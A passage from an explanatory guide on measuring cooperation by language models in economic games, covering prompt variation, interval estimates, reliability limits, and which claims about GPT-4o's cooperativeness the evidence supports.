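An evaluator can run these tests without collecting more answers than the original experiment did. Five wordings, two sets of labels, two orders and five values of m make 100 prompts. One answer to each gives 20 answers for every value of m. If the model cooperates in 19 of them, even the simple Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%, so this design can detect only large effects. It would still reveal more about the model's preferences than 100 answers to one prompt.

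Huynh and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how cooperation changes when they multiply all the payoffs. A change in cooperation is a useful warning sign, although higher stakes, unlike new labels, can give a player a reason to choose differently. Ye and colleagues likewise distinguish changes to a test that matter to a claim from changes that should be irrelevant. Changes that matter can show where the claim holds, while changes that should be irrelevant can show that a result depends on how researchers built the test.

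### Step 5: See whether the result predicts another task

If the cooperation rate reflects a general disposition, it should help predict what the model does in other tasks. To test this, the evaluator should choose a second task and write down the prediction before seeing the results. A task that involves sharing a limited computing budget is a better choice than another game with two labelled options. The evaluator should also test several models, because if they all cooperate in the second task, the results can't show whether the original rates were informative.

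A cooperation rate may predict other behaviour poorly because it was measured unreliably. Lin explains that a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If cooperation rates have a reliability of 0.40 across equivalent prompts, their correlation with behaviour in another task can't exceed about 0.63. Averaging over more wordings of the prompt raises this limit.

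The table shows the evidence that different claims need and how far they hold for GPT-4o.

| Claim | Evidence needed | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperates in this setup" | The exact model version, prompt and settings, enough repeats, a suitable interval and the share of invalid answers | Li and Shirado's result supports this for their prompt |
| "Is disposed to cooperate by default" | No aim in the prompt, a check that the model understands the game, and similar results across wordings, labels and orders | Doubtful, since it never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' one-shot game with neutral labels |
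| "Cares about others' payoffs" | Choices that follow the partner's payoffs when costs change, tests of the rival explanations, and correct predictions in new games | Weak evidence, because it gives in dictator games but hardly responds to changed payoffs in others |
| "Will cooperate when deployed" | Tests of what the model does with the instructions, tools and partners it will have in use, repeated after each update | A one-shot game in a prompt provides almost no evidence |

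Lin agrees with Ye and colleagues that stronger claims need more evidence, but they rank claims differently. Lin sets the highest standard for claims that a model's internal processes explain human thinking. Ye and colleagues set it for claims that guide policy, because mistakes in policy can do the most harm. In the case of cooperation, claims about a model's motives also need different kinds of evidence from claims about deployment. A model that cares about others may still fail to cooperate because it misjudges a situation, and a selfish model may cooperate reliably because it benefits from doing so.

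An evaluator who only wants to predict behaviour in a fixed setup may not need to know the model's preferences. For example, a company might use one model version to decide whether to share spare computing capacity, always with the same prompt and the same two options. If the model shared in 95 of 100 trials under those conditions, the company can expect it to share in roughly 890 to 980 of the next 1,000 cases, whether it is generous, following a habit or reacting to a word in the prompt.

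This prediction fails if the conditions change, for example if a customer adds an instruction to save money or sharing becomes more expensive. The company would then need to know which features of the situation had led the model to share, and the tests in step 4 would help it find out. Vaccaro warns that providers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so the company should keep the original prompts and rerun them regularly.
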